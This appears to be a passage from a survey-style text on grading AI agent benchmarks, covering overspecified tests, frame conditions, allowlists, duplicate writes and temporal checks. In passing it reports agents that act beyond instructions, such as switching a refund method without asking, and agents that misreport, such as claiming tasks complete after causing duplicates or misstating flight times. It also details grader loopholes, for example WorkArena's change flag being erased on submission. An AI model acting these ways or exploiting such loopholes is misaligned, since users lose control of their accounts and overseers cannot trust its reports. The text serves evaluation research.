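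On a desktop computer, a task's results may be anywhere, such as in a spreadsheet, a browser profile or an application's settings. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier benchmarks for assuming that each task had a single solution. In their benchmark, *OSWorld*, each of the 369 tasks has its own evaluation script. The script may first do some post-processing, such as saving an open file. A *getter* then retrieves the relevant evidence from the virtual machine or the internet, and an evaluation function tests it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookies and the function checks whether Amazon's are gone. If the right answer changes over time, as with a researcher's citation count, the getter looks up the current value when the script runs.

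These scripts take a lot of work to write. The benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions, and its builders sometimes needed reverse-engineering tools to get the evidence, for instance to decrypt account details in an email program. The choice of evidence also affects what the task tests. A check that looks only for Amazon's cookies would pass a run that deleted every other site's cookies too. If the script saves a document that the agent left unsaved, the task no longer tests whether the agent saved it.

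Some required results can't be checked by inspecting a database field or file. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a framework for agent benchmarks, uses ordinary assertions to check actions and records, and a language model to answer narrow questions about meaning, such as whether the agent's reply makes clear that a hotel guest's room preference is not guaranteed.

### Overspecified tests

A check can also require a detail of one solution that the task itself does not require. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call such tests overspecified. Tests meet their definition if they would reject even one reasonable, correct solution by a competent developer who has read the task but has seen neither the tests nor the original solution.

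The dinner grader would be overspecified if it required the description "Friday dinner". An author could easily add that assertion while looking at the reference run, but might never add it when writing assertions from the user's request.

In coding benchmarks, the problem comes from the source of the tests. SWE-bench and its successors take real issues from software projects, along with the tests that accompanied the original fix. Some tests check that existing features still work. Others fail before the fix and pass afterwards, so they act as postconditions. Developers wrote most of these postcondition tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

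One of Aggarwal and Hu's examples is an issue in Django, a framework for building websites. A date field crashed when it received an extremely large year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, but the issue doesn't specify that value. The field already returns other invalid dates as the user submitted them. A fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

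### False rejections on computer-use benchmarks

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies read every run, including its screenshots, and classified it as a genuine failure, a grader error, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, either about the verdict or about why the agent had failed, and 30 on which they agreed. Only the models labelled the other 46 runs.

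The audit found that 23 of the 150 FAIL verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Runs | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong FAILs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
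| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | An answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench had the same share of wrong FAILs, but for different reasons. WebArena's string matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench's tasks depend on the live web, where one agent got a search engine error and then ran into a CAPTCHA. OSWorld had both problems, since its state checks rejected eight valid solutions and one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

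WorkArena did best, with no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, perhaps because its form tasks specify the fields to fill and the values to enter, which leaves less room for valid variants. But with so few runs, the true rate of wrong verdicts could still be above 10%.

The overall figure also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that both people and models reviewed, the share of FAILs that an annotator considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The two models also detected fewer grader errors when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, dropping from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

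Dong and colleagues audited no PASS verdicts, so their results can't be used to estimate false acceptances. The results don't establish the graders' recall either, because that depends on how many correct runs passed. If 10.7% of FAILs are false rejections and every PASS is right, a grader that passes 50 of 100 runs has rejected about five correct ones, and its recall is about 90%. Under the same assumptions, a grader that passes only 10 has rejected nearly ten correct runs, and its recall is about 51%.

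Scripted graders sometimes accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. *Veritas* tested the official graders for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own evaluation program. On 27 of these tasks, the grader made at least one of these errors.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench tests

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove overspecified tests. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much. In one task, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its arguments, but the test required a deprecation warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

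OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. One annotator's objection was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

Many bad tests survived even so. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4%:

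- In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A correct solution that uses another name, or has no such function, crashes on import.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
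- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 difficult tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside this group.

An overspecified test can also favour an agent that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A PASS on such tasks may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

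OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers found 249. Overly strict tests were among the main causes, but the engineers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little.

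Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests across both benchmarks. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged a task only if both models classified it as overspecified. On held-out labeled tasks, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

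Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and regraded 2,186 code changes that had failed only the tests for the new fix. With the looser tests, 61% passed. This is an upper bound on the share of correct solutions, because looser tests can also let wrong changes through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of these the changes they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

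False rejections can be hard to notice because a FAIL looks like an ordinary mistake by the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

### Deciding whether a property is required

The instructions that Aggarwal and Hu gave their judges can be adapted into a procedure for other agent tasks.

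1. List everything the grader requires, including details hidden inside a larger comparison. A test that two records are equal may require a particular spelling, order, date format and default setting.
2. For each property, find the words in the task that require it. The builders of *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, did this for 1,032 of their 1,114 tests.
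3. If the task contains no such words, look at what else the agent could consult, such as a policy document, the user's standing instructions or the conventions of an existing project. The property is implied if these sources leave only one reasonable choice. A rule that the agent had no way to discover doesn't count.
4. For anything left over, try to describe a reasonable correct run that violates the property. If such a run exists, the property is an accident of the reference. This holds even if most agents would happen to make the same choice as the reference.
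5. Remove or loosen the accidental requirements, or add them to the task description. Then check that valid variants pass and that wrong runs still fail.

Suppose the dinner agent also has a written policy that all payment requests must be private. The procedure would then sort some possible assertions as follows:

| Property | Where it comes from | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a new request for $30 | The user's request and the payment records | Required by the task |
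| Each request is private | The written policy | Implied by policy |
| Each description is exactly "Friday dinner" | The reference run | Accident |
| Chloe's request comes last | The reference run | Accident |
| The agent opened the note | The reference run | Accident |

A payment request with no description is harder to judge. Some users would call it careless, while others would say their coworkers know what the $30 is for. Neither the user's instructions nor the policy covers this, so the task author should either accept blank descriptions or tell the agent to include one.

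Numerical thresholds need their own check, because an author may set one that the prescribed method can't meet. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* solved every case using the method its specification required of the agent, and recorded the error.

Loosening an assertion can also go too far. One of Aggarwal and Hu's repaired tests accepts any absolute path that contains the program name `pylint`. A correct solution now passes, but so would one that returned `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

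## Checking that nothing else changed

The dinner grader's three assertions don't cover the user's privacy setting, the text messages or a second request to Ben. To reject the runs with harmful extra actions, the grader also needs a *frame condition*, a statement of what the task must leave unchanged. An author can't list every item that must stay the same, because that includes nearly everything in the user's accounts.

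### The frame problem

This difficulty is old in artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and makes a call. To prove that the plan works, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a full description might need *n* × *m* assumptions, nearly all of them that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem.

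People who specify ordinary software have this problem too. A specification usually gives a precondition, which must hold before a procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterward. In *"And nothing else"*, the forerunner of their 1995 paper, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter gave examples in which such specifications become long and hard to change. They traced the problem to having no way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else". Without that clause, a procedure that sends Ben a request and also deletes Ana's account still meets the specification for sending Ben a request.

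One solution is to forbid changes to anything the postcondition doesn't mention. *Framing the frame problem (new paper)* (Meyer, 2015) describes a method that infers from a routine's postcondition what the routine may change, so programmers don't have to write frame specifications. For the dinner task, this would allow three new requests and no other changes.

### Comparing the changes with an allowed set

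A grader has an easier job than McCarthy and Hayes's program because it can look at the environment before and after the run, so it doesn't have to predict what an action will leave unchanged. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks, takes a snapshot of the database tables at both points and computes which records the run added, deleted or modified.

Suppose the grader first drops fields that don't matter to the task, such as record numbers and times. Let Δ(*a*) be the collection of changes that remain for run *a*, and let *m*(*c*) be the number of times that change *c* occurs in it. The task's author defines an allowed collection *A*, which contains each change *c* up to *u*(*c*) times. The frame condition is

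Δ(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that *m*(*c*) ≤ *u*(*c*) for every change *c*.

A change that the author didn't list has *u*(*c*) = 0. Postconditions can be written as minimum counts, ℓ(*c*), so the whole grader requires ℓ(*c*) ≤ *m*(*c*) ≤ *u*(*c*). In the dinner task, the minimum and maximum are both 1 for each of the three requests.

| Change | Allowed count | Reference run | Missing request | Duplicate request | Changed setting | Message to an outsider |
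|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New $30 request to Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New $30 request to Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New $30 request to Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Future payments made public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New text message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Verdict** | | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

The valid variants have the same counts as the reference run, provided the grader ignores descriptions, so they pass.

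Only the 2 in Ben's row exposes the duplicate. The app's database stores his two requests as separate records, numbered, say, 502 and 504. Once the grader drops those numbers, the records are identical, and an ordinary mathematical set keeps only one copy of identical members. This normalisation lets valid variants pass, but it also hides the duplicate unless the grader counts identical records.

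Matching requests by receiver has the same effect, so AppWorld's dictionary of recipients and amounts is the same with or without Ben's second request. Asserting that there are exactly three new requests fails the run, because there are four. AppWorld's check of which tables changed misses the duplicate, because it is in a table that the task has to change anyway.

### Repeated writes in AppWorld

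Abrich tested how well the shipped graders enforce frame conditions by adding one unrequested change to a benchmark's reference solution. The edited solution ran through the benchmark's normal actions, and the unmodified grader scored it. Because the added action might have changed nothing, in which case a PASS would be correct, Abrich checked the environment with separate queries before calling the grader. For AppWorld, these queries read counters that rise whenever a write adds, updates or removes a row. A PASS counted as a false acceptance only if the counters rose more in the edited run than in the correct run.

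The AppWorld audit covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. Each edited run repeated the last write.

| Effect of the repeated write | Templates | Tasks | Verdict of AppWorld's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional write counted | 11 | 33 | PASS on all 33 |
| Additional write counted | 3 | 9 | FAIL on all 9 |
| Additional write counted | 2 | 6 | PASS on all 6 |

The 33 passes in the top row include runs that liked the same song twice. They are probably harmless, but the counters don't compare values, so Abrich left them unconfirmed. The six confirmed false acceptances come from the dinner template and a template in which the agent adds songs to a queue. The queue tests compare songs as sets, which merge repeats just as the dictionary does.

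In other templates, AppWorld's tests rejected a repeated payment and a repeated text message, and the benchmark's guide for task authors recommends counting new records. The fault therefore lies in the tests for particular tasks and is easy to fix. Abrich added one count assertion to a copy of each affected template's tests. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs, as well as all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. Twelve of those 13 had made the same change as the reference solution, so they are weak evidence of how the repaired tests would treat an unusual valid run. The other had also started playing music without being asked, which a count of queued songs can't detect.

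Agents sometimes repeat a payment request without anyone planting the error. Of the 249 published AppWorld baseline runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so none received an undeserved PASS. However, these runs come from AppWorld's test tasks, which include neither of the templates with the loophole.

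### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena's form tasks already have a frame check. A script on the page monitors the fields outside the task and sets a flag if one changes. The grader fails any run whose flag is set. But the script stores the flag in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag.

Abrich paired runs that filled only the requested fields with runs that also filled one extra field. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs. A separate query of the saved record confirmed the unwanted value each time. The 36 pairs cover only 12 fields on two forms, with three repetitions each. Another 48 planned pairs were unusable, 27 because WorkArena kept generating new serial numbers for hardware records and 21 because the field was hidden or locked.

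BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls the grader after every step. An agent that fills the last field and submits the form in one step still gets no check between the two. To cover agents that take smaller steps, Abrich repeated the experiment on the same 12 fields with a check after each entry. The grader detected all 12 extra fields when they were filled first. When they were filled last, it detected the four drop-down menus but gave full reward to all eight runs with an extra text field or an extra link to another record.

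Abrich's explanation is that a browser registers a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks the submit button, and the flag disappears with the page a moment later. A repaired grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

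As with the omissions and wrong values, Abrich wrote these edits by hand after reading the graders' code, so they show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents benefit from them. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich planted was a repeat of the last call, so the audit doesn't show whether AppWorld's tests would detect a deleted contact or an edited note.

In *Mutation testing of task-scoped state oracles in software-agent benchmarks*, Sun (2026) altered saved copies of valid final states instead of running edited actions, and gave the copies to the official graders of τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox, another benchmark of tool use. As Abrich reports, the graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes to unrelated data in ToolSandbox. Alterations of that kind didn't apply to the AppWorld sample, so its results don't conflict with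 Abrich's duplicates. Altering a saved state is quicker than running an agent's actions again, but it could produce a state that no sequence of tool calls would reach.

### When agents repeat a write

A count assertion is most useful where agents are likely to send the same write twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies when this happens, using a sandbox of six simulated services that can lose, delay or repeat an agent's requests. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. The table gives the results for the six strongest of the nine models.

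| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service executed it, but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It was still in transit and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Strong models usually check whether a write went through before they resend it. This works when only the reply was lost, because the record is already there, but it fails when the write is still in transit. Suppose the request to Ben times out and the app shows no trace of it. If the request never arrived, the agent must resend it to complete the task. But a slow request would look the same to the agent, so it would resend that too, and Ben would get two requests. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking avoids this unless the agent knows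 how long a write can stay in transit.

An idempotency key avoids duplicate writes. The agent attaches this label to a write and reuses it for any retry, so the service executes the write only once. When Li allowed a key on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

These results make it harder to use count assertions to grade agents. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message, and eight of the nine models produced a duplicate in 74% or 75% of such episodes. Without a key, an agent that sends the request cannot prevent the duplicate. The duplicate still leaves the user worse off, but the FAIL reflects the tool's design more than the agent's behaviour. Benchmark authors who want to grade agents should leave out such faults or supply keys.

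Li's grader also counts effects that the agent later undoes. It reads a ledger of everything the services executed, so a double charge followed by a refund still counts as two charges. In the formula above, *m*(*c*) would become the number of times the change took effect during the run, instead of the number that remain at the end. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also argues for looking beyond the final state, which may appear correct despite redundant writes to external services. The agent's own report can't replace the ledger, because agents in Li's main experiment reported the task complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.

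### Forbidding unlisted changes or listed harms

Setting *u*(*c*) = 0 for every unlisted change makes *A* an allowlist. An author can instead write a denylist of harmful changes and permit everything else.

*Agent-Diff* uses an allowlist for its 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each assertion specifies the type of change (addition, deletion or update), which table it affects, what the fields must contain and how many such changes to expect. Every change in the run must match an assertion or involve only fields that the task's author chose to ignore. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user asked. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. If the agent also renamed an unrelated folder, it would score zero.

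In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the goal database, so an unrelated change to a record should cause a failure, as it does in *Agent-Diff*. Pysklo and colleagues, however, describe τ-bench as ignoring changes to unrelated state. The practical difference is that someone writing an *Agent-Diff* test can specify which fields may vary and leave the others strict.

To compare the drawbacks of the two designs, suppose the payment app can bill only saved contacts, and Chloe isn't one yet. The allowlist contains only the three requests. The denylist contains duplicate requests, payments, deletions and changes to privacy settings. Each run below sends the three correct requests and makes one other change.

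| Additional change | Acceptable? | Allowlist | Denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds Chloe as a contact in order to bill her | Yes | FAIL | PASS |
| Leaves a note listing who has paid | Probably | FAIL | PASS |
| Sends Ben a second request | No | FAIL | FAIL |
| Texts the coworkers' manager | No | FAIL | PASS |
| Blocks Dev in the payment app | No | FAIL | PASS |

The allowlist falsely rejects the run that adds Chloe and probably the one with the note, while the denylist falsely accepts the last two runs. An allowlist can also accept harmful changes if one of its entries is too broad, as when AppWorld permits changes to the whole table of payment requests.

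Adding necessary postconditions never causes a check to reject a correct run, but adding a frame condition, which requires that nothing unlisted changed, can do so unless the list covers every change that a correct run might make. BFCL's strict comparisons, for example, rejected runs over irrelevant differences in the final state. *Beyond Approved Actions* reports better results with a system that compares an operation's lasting changes with an outcome approved in advance. On twelve business tasks, the system accepted every clean run and rejected the wrong outcomes in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. However, clean runs that lead to an approved outcome hardly test whether the system would accept a different outcome that is just as good.

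An allowlist seems the better default, because its mistakes are easier to find. When it wrongly rejects a run, the grader names the unexplained change, and the author can decide whether to add it to the list. When a denylist misses something, the run passes, and few people review passing runs. The author can also be stricter where more is at stake, forbidding all unlisted payments, messages, deletions and permission changes while permitting new notes and drafts. For the remaining cases, the grader could return no verdict and refer the change to a person, which is safer than asking a language model because model judges often miss side effects.

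One objection to allowlists is that the agent never sees them, so it may fail for breaking a rule it was never told. Blocking Dev is wrong whether or not the instructions mention it, but an agent could reasonably assume that leaving a note is fine. Stating more of the rules in the task makes grading fairer but can also change how agents behave. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% of episodes in which checking could have prevented them. A benchmark that states its frame condition may therefore make agents look more careful than they would be with ordinary requests.

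Allowlists also assume that the agent caused every change. According to Microsoft's description of ThinkingBox, grading by final state requires the benchmark to control the starting point and every way the state can change. Abrich's WorkArena experiments ran on an instance that other people could write to, so a strict comparison of the whole database could have counted someone else's edit against the agent. Faulty tools can also make an agent fail unfairly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked individual tools in four benchmarks against contracts for what each should do, and confirmed seven tool defects. If a tool writes something that its description doesn't mention, the agent that called it may fail for a change it could not have foreseen.

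### Timestamps, logs, caches and preparatory changes

Even a correct run changes more than the user asked for. Sending Ana a request may also update the user's last-activity time, add a line to a log, refresh a cached list and create a notification. An allowlist has to account for all of these changes, but they need different treatment.

- **Timestamps.** The grader should ignore the field and still compare the rest of the record. *Agent-Diff* does this for fields such as `updated_at`, which records the last modification. A write that saves a record with the same contents then passes, which is usually right.
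- **Logs.** An agent can hardly avoid adding entries to a log. It should almost never edit or delete existing ones, so the grader can permit additions and forbid everything else.
- **Caches.** An app can rebuild a cache from other data, so the grader can normally leave it out. The grader should first make sure that the data underneath hasn't changed.
- **Notifications.** Pysklo and colleagues class these with caches, as internal effects that don't matter for evaluation. In the dinner task, though, the second notification is part of what makes the duplicate annoying. A count of requests catches it anyway, but a tool that could send a reminder without creating a new request would need a separate check.

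Replaying the reference solution, as τ-bench does, automatically adds these by-products to the allowed set, but only the ones that solution produced.

Preparatory changes are harder to handle because they differ between correct runs. One agent may have to add Chloe as a contact before billing her, while another may use a tool that bills her by telephone number. The author can allow the new contact without requiring it by setting its minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1. With no maximum, the check would pass even if the agent imported the user's whole address book.

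Temporary files raise the question of whether an agent has to clean up after itself. If an agent saves a list of who has paid and then deletes the list, a comparison of the start and end states shows nothing, while a ledger shows two writes. If the agent leaves the list behind, both methods detect it. The simplest policy is to give agents a folder for working files and leave that folder out of the comparison. If an agent leaves a file anywhere else, the author has to decide whether the user would tolerate the clutter.

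### Extras that leave no stored change

A state comparison detects only changes in what the environment stores. It can detect the text to the coworkers' manager because the simulated phone keeps a record of sent messages. If the agent instead pasted the user's payment history into a web search, perhaps to find out what an entry meant, the search company would have the history, but the databases would look the same as after a clean run.

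A change that the grader permits can also contain a disclosure. Suppose Ben's request has the right receiver and amount and isn't duplicated, but its description is "You and Ana are the only ones who never pay." If the grader ignores descriptions so that "Friday dinner" and "your share of Friday's pizza" can both pass, it will accept this one too. The grader has to check what the description reveals, but it doesn't have to require any particular wording.

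A benchmark can detect some disclosures by recording everything that leaves the simulated environment, including web searches and the addresses of pages the agent opens. The grader can then treat an outgoing message containing private data as one more change with an allowed count of zero. Reading is harder to check, because an agent that opens the user's medical notes and sends nothing leaves a record only in the log of its tool calls.

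## Checking the order and conduct of the run

The log of tool calls records what an agent read, when it took each action, and which actions it later reversed. A grader cannot recover the timing or the reversals from the final state.

Suppose the user adds a sentence to the dinner request: "Check the list with me before you send anything." Each of these runs ends with the same accounts as a clean run, including $30 requests to Ana, Ben and Chloe:

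- The agent makes the user's payments public while it works, then makes them private again. For a few minutes anyone could look at them.
- The agent sends the requests without showing the user the list.
- The agent opens the user's medical notes while looking for the restaurant bill.

Benchmarks often have the means to catch such runs but don't use them. According to *A Matter of TASTE*, τ-bench supports checks on an agent's actions and messages, but most tasks leave them out of the main reward. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and had GPT-5 review the transcripts for six kinds of violation, such as breaking policy, misreporting data or ignoring the customer's stated wishes. GPT-5 found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had passed, depending on the model and the type of task. When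 violations counted as failures, Mistral-Large-3's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had scored lower, moved ahead with 27%.

In one of these runs, a customer changing a flight asked for the refund to go on a travel certificate. When the tool rejected the certificate, the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The target database happened to specify the gift card, so the run received full marks. The agent had also told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m.

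The 27% to 78% range covers more than the order of actions. On the airline tasks, 35% to 65% of the violations were misstatements of policy or data. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with it on 124, so most of the flagged violations seem real. They didn't do the same for unflagged runs, which may contain violations that GPT-5 missed.

### What must happen and what must never happen

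"The user approves the list" is a liveness property, the computer science term for a rule that something must happen. "The agent never makes payments public" is a safety property, a rule that something must never happen.

A grader can't return FAIL for a missing approval until the run is over, because the agent might still ask for it at the next step. But if the agent makes payments public at step 7, it breaks the privacy rule immediately, and nothing it does afterward can repair that. The grader can therefore identify the exact step where the violation occurred. Software that monitors the agent during the run could block the call before it takes effect.

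### Milestones and minefields

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of rule in its benchmark of 1,032 tasks for a phone-style assistant. A *milestone* is an event that must happen during the run, and a *minefield* is one that must not.

In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
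2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The milestones form a directed graph. It resembles the ARE verifier's dependency graph, but its nodes can be states as well as actions. No arrow joins milestones 1 and 2, so the agent can reach them in either order.

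ToolSandbox scores a trajectory as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn.
2. It calculates how similar each milestone is to each snapshot, from 0 to 1. Within a record, it compares each field separately and takes the geometric mean. If the phone number matches exactly and the text scores 0.64, the result is √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. A wrong number gives 0, however good the text is.
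3. It considers every way of pairing milestones with snapshots that respects the arrows, and keeps the pairing with the highest average similarity.
4. It matches the minefields in the same way. Any similarity above zero sets the score for the whole run to zero.

In symbols, where M₊ stands for the milestones and M₋ for the minefields:

score = score(M₊) × 𝟙[score(M₋) = 0]

The last factor is 1 if no minefield matches and 0 otherwise. An agent that turns on cellular service and finds the contact but never sends the message scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Extra steps do not lower the score, so an agent can try to send the message, get an error, fix the setting and try again.

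Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in tasks that the agent can't complete because they have withheld a tool it needs. In one of these tasks, the agent has no way to learn the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up a current time, called the tool and scored zero.

The dinner task could have these two milestones and two minefields:

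| Rule | Event or state | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | The user approves a list with Ana, Ben and Chloe at $30 each | Before B |
| Milestone B | The payment database contains the three new requests | After A |
| Minefield C | The user's future payments become public | At any turn |
| Minefield D | The agent tells someone who wasn't at the dinner who owes money | At any turn |

Minefield C catches an agent that makes payments public and then switches the setting back, because a snapshot in between shows the public setting. But an agent that sends the requests first and asks for approval afterward still gets full marks. The requests are still in the database after the user approves, so a later snapshot matches milestone B. ToolSandbox can catch this with another check, which detects any change to a chosen database between two milestones. The author could add a milestone for the start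 of the run and require the payment database to stay the same from there until milestone A.

Minefields also need exact checks. ToolSandbox compares messages by the words they share, and a single shared word gives a similarity above zero. If minefield D used that comparison without also checking the recipient, a harmless message could reduce the score to zero.

Lu and colleagues report that writing these rules requires deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations. A second annotator attempted each task in the agent's place, and several models then went through at least four rounds of tests. ToolSandbox doesn't cover mandatory confirmation, so milestone A goes beyond that work.

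### Checking "confirm before sending"

An author can also write an order rule as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the tool calls of agents, includes the operator W, or "weak until". The approval rule becomes:

(¬request) W approval

This means that no request occurs before an approval, and none occurs at all if approval never comes. The grader checks this by reading the trace from the beginning and tracking only whether an approval has occurred. If it reaches a request first, it returns FAIL at that step. If the agent opens the payment history, bills Ana, gets approval and then bills Ben and Chloe, the run fails at its second event.

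The rule that the approval must come before every request allows many orders. Suppose a run consists of two lookups, one approval and three requests. These six events can occur in 6! = 720 orders, and the approval comes before all three requests in a quarter of them, so 180 pass. If the author also required both lookups to come before the approval, only 2! × 3! = 12 orders would pass. Requiring an exact match with the reference order would leave one.

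Small differences in definition can change the verdict. In *AgentLTL*, Before(*t*₁, *t*₂) is true only if both tools are called and the first call to *t*₁ comes before the first call to *t*₂. If approval is a tool call, Before(approval, request) wrongly rejects a run in which everyone has already paid and the agent rightly sends nothing. It also accepts a run in which the user approves a request to Ana and the agent then bills both Ana and a stranger, because the first approval came before the first request.

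*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines Before differently. The rule applies only if the later call happens, and it can compare that call with the output of the earlier one. A rule could therefore require every recipient to appear on the list the user approved. Before can refer only to earlier outputs, because the system doesn't have access to later ones. A separate predicate, Seq, requires the whole sequence to take place.

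### Checking only the end in GameLogicBench

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured what a grader misses when it checks only the final state. The benchmark has 72 tasks in which a coding agent writes rules for games made with the Godot engine. The grader runs the finished game in several scenarios and checks its state at every tick, the smallest step of the simulation. In one task, the agent programs an enemy to cross a walled arena without touching a wall. An enemy that clips a corner can still finish at the goal, just like one that touched nothing.

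Che and colleagues compared the full grader with two weaker versions on 36 of the tasks. They used 666 faulty programs, each missing one required capability, and the solutions from 20 combinations of model and agent software.

| Weaker grader | Faulty programs accepted | Failed solutions that now passed | Increase in mean solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, final state only | 236 of 666 (35.4%) | 64 of 488 (13.1%) | 8.9 points |
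| Every tick, but only the example scenario that agents could see | 508 of 666 (76.3%) | 418 of 488 (85.7%) | 58.1 points |

The final-state grader accepted faulty programs on 34 of the 36 tasks. It did better on the agents' own failed solutions, which suggests that real mistakes are more likely than planted ones to show up in the final state. Checking every tick in a single scenario was much worse than checking the final state in every scenario, so detailed rules don't make up for testing too few scenarios.

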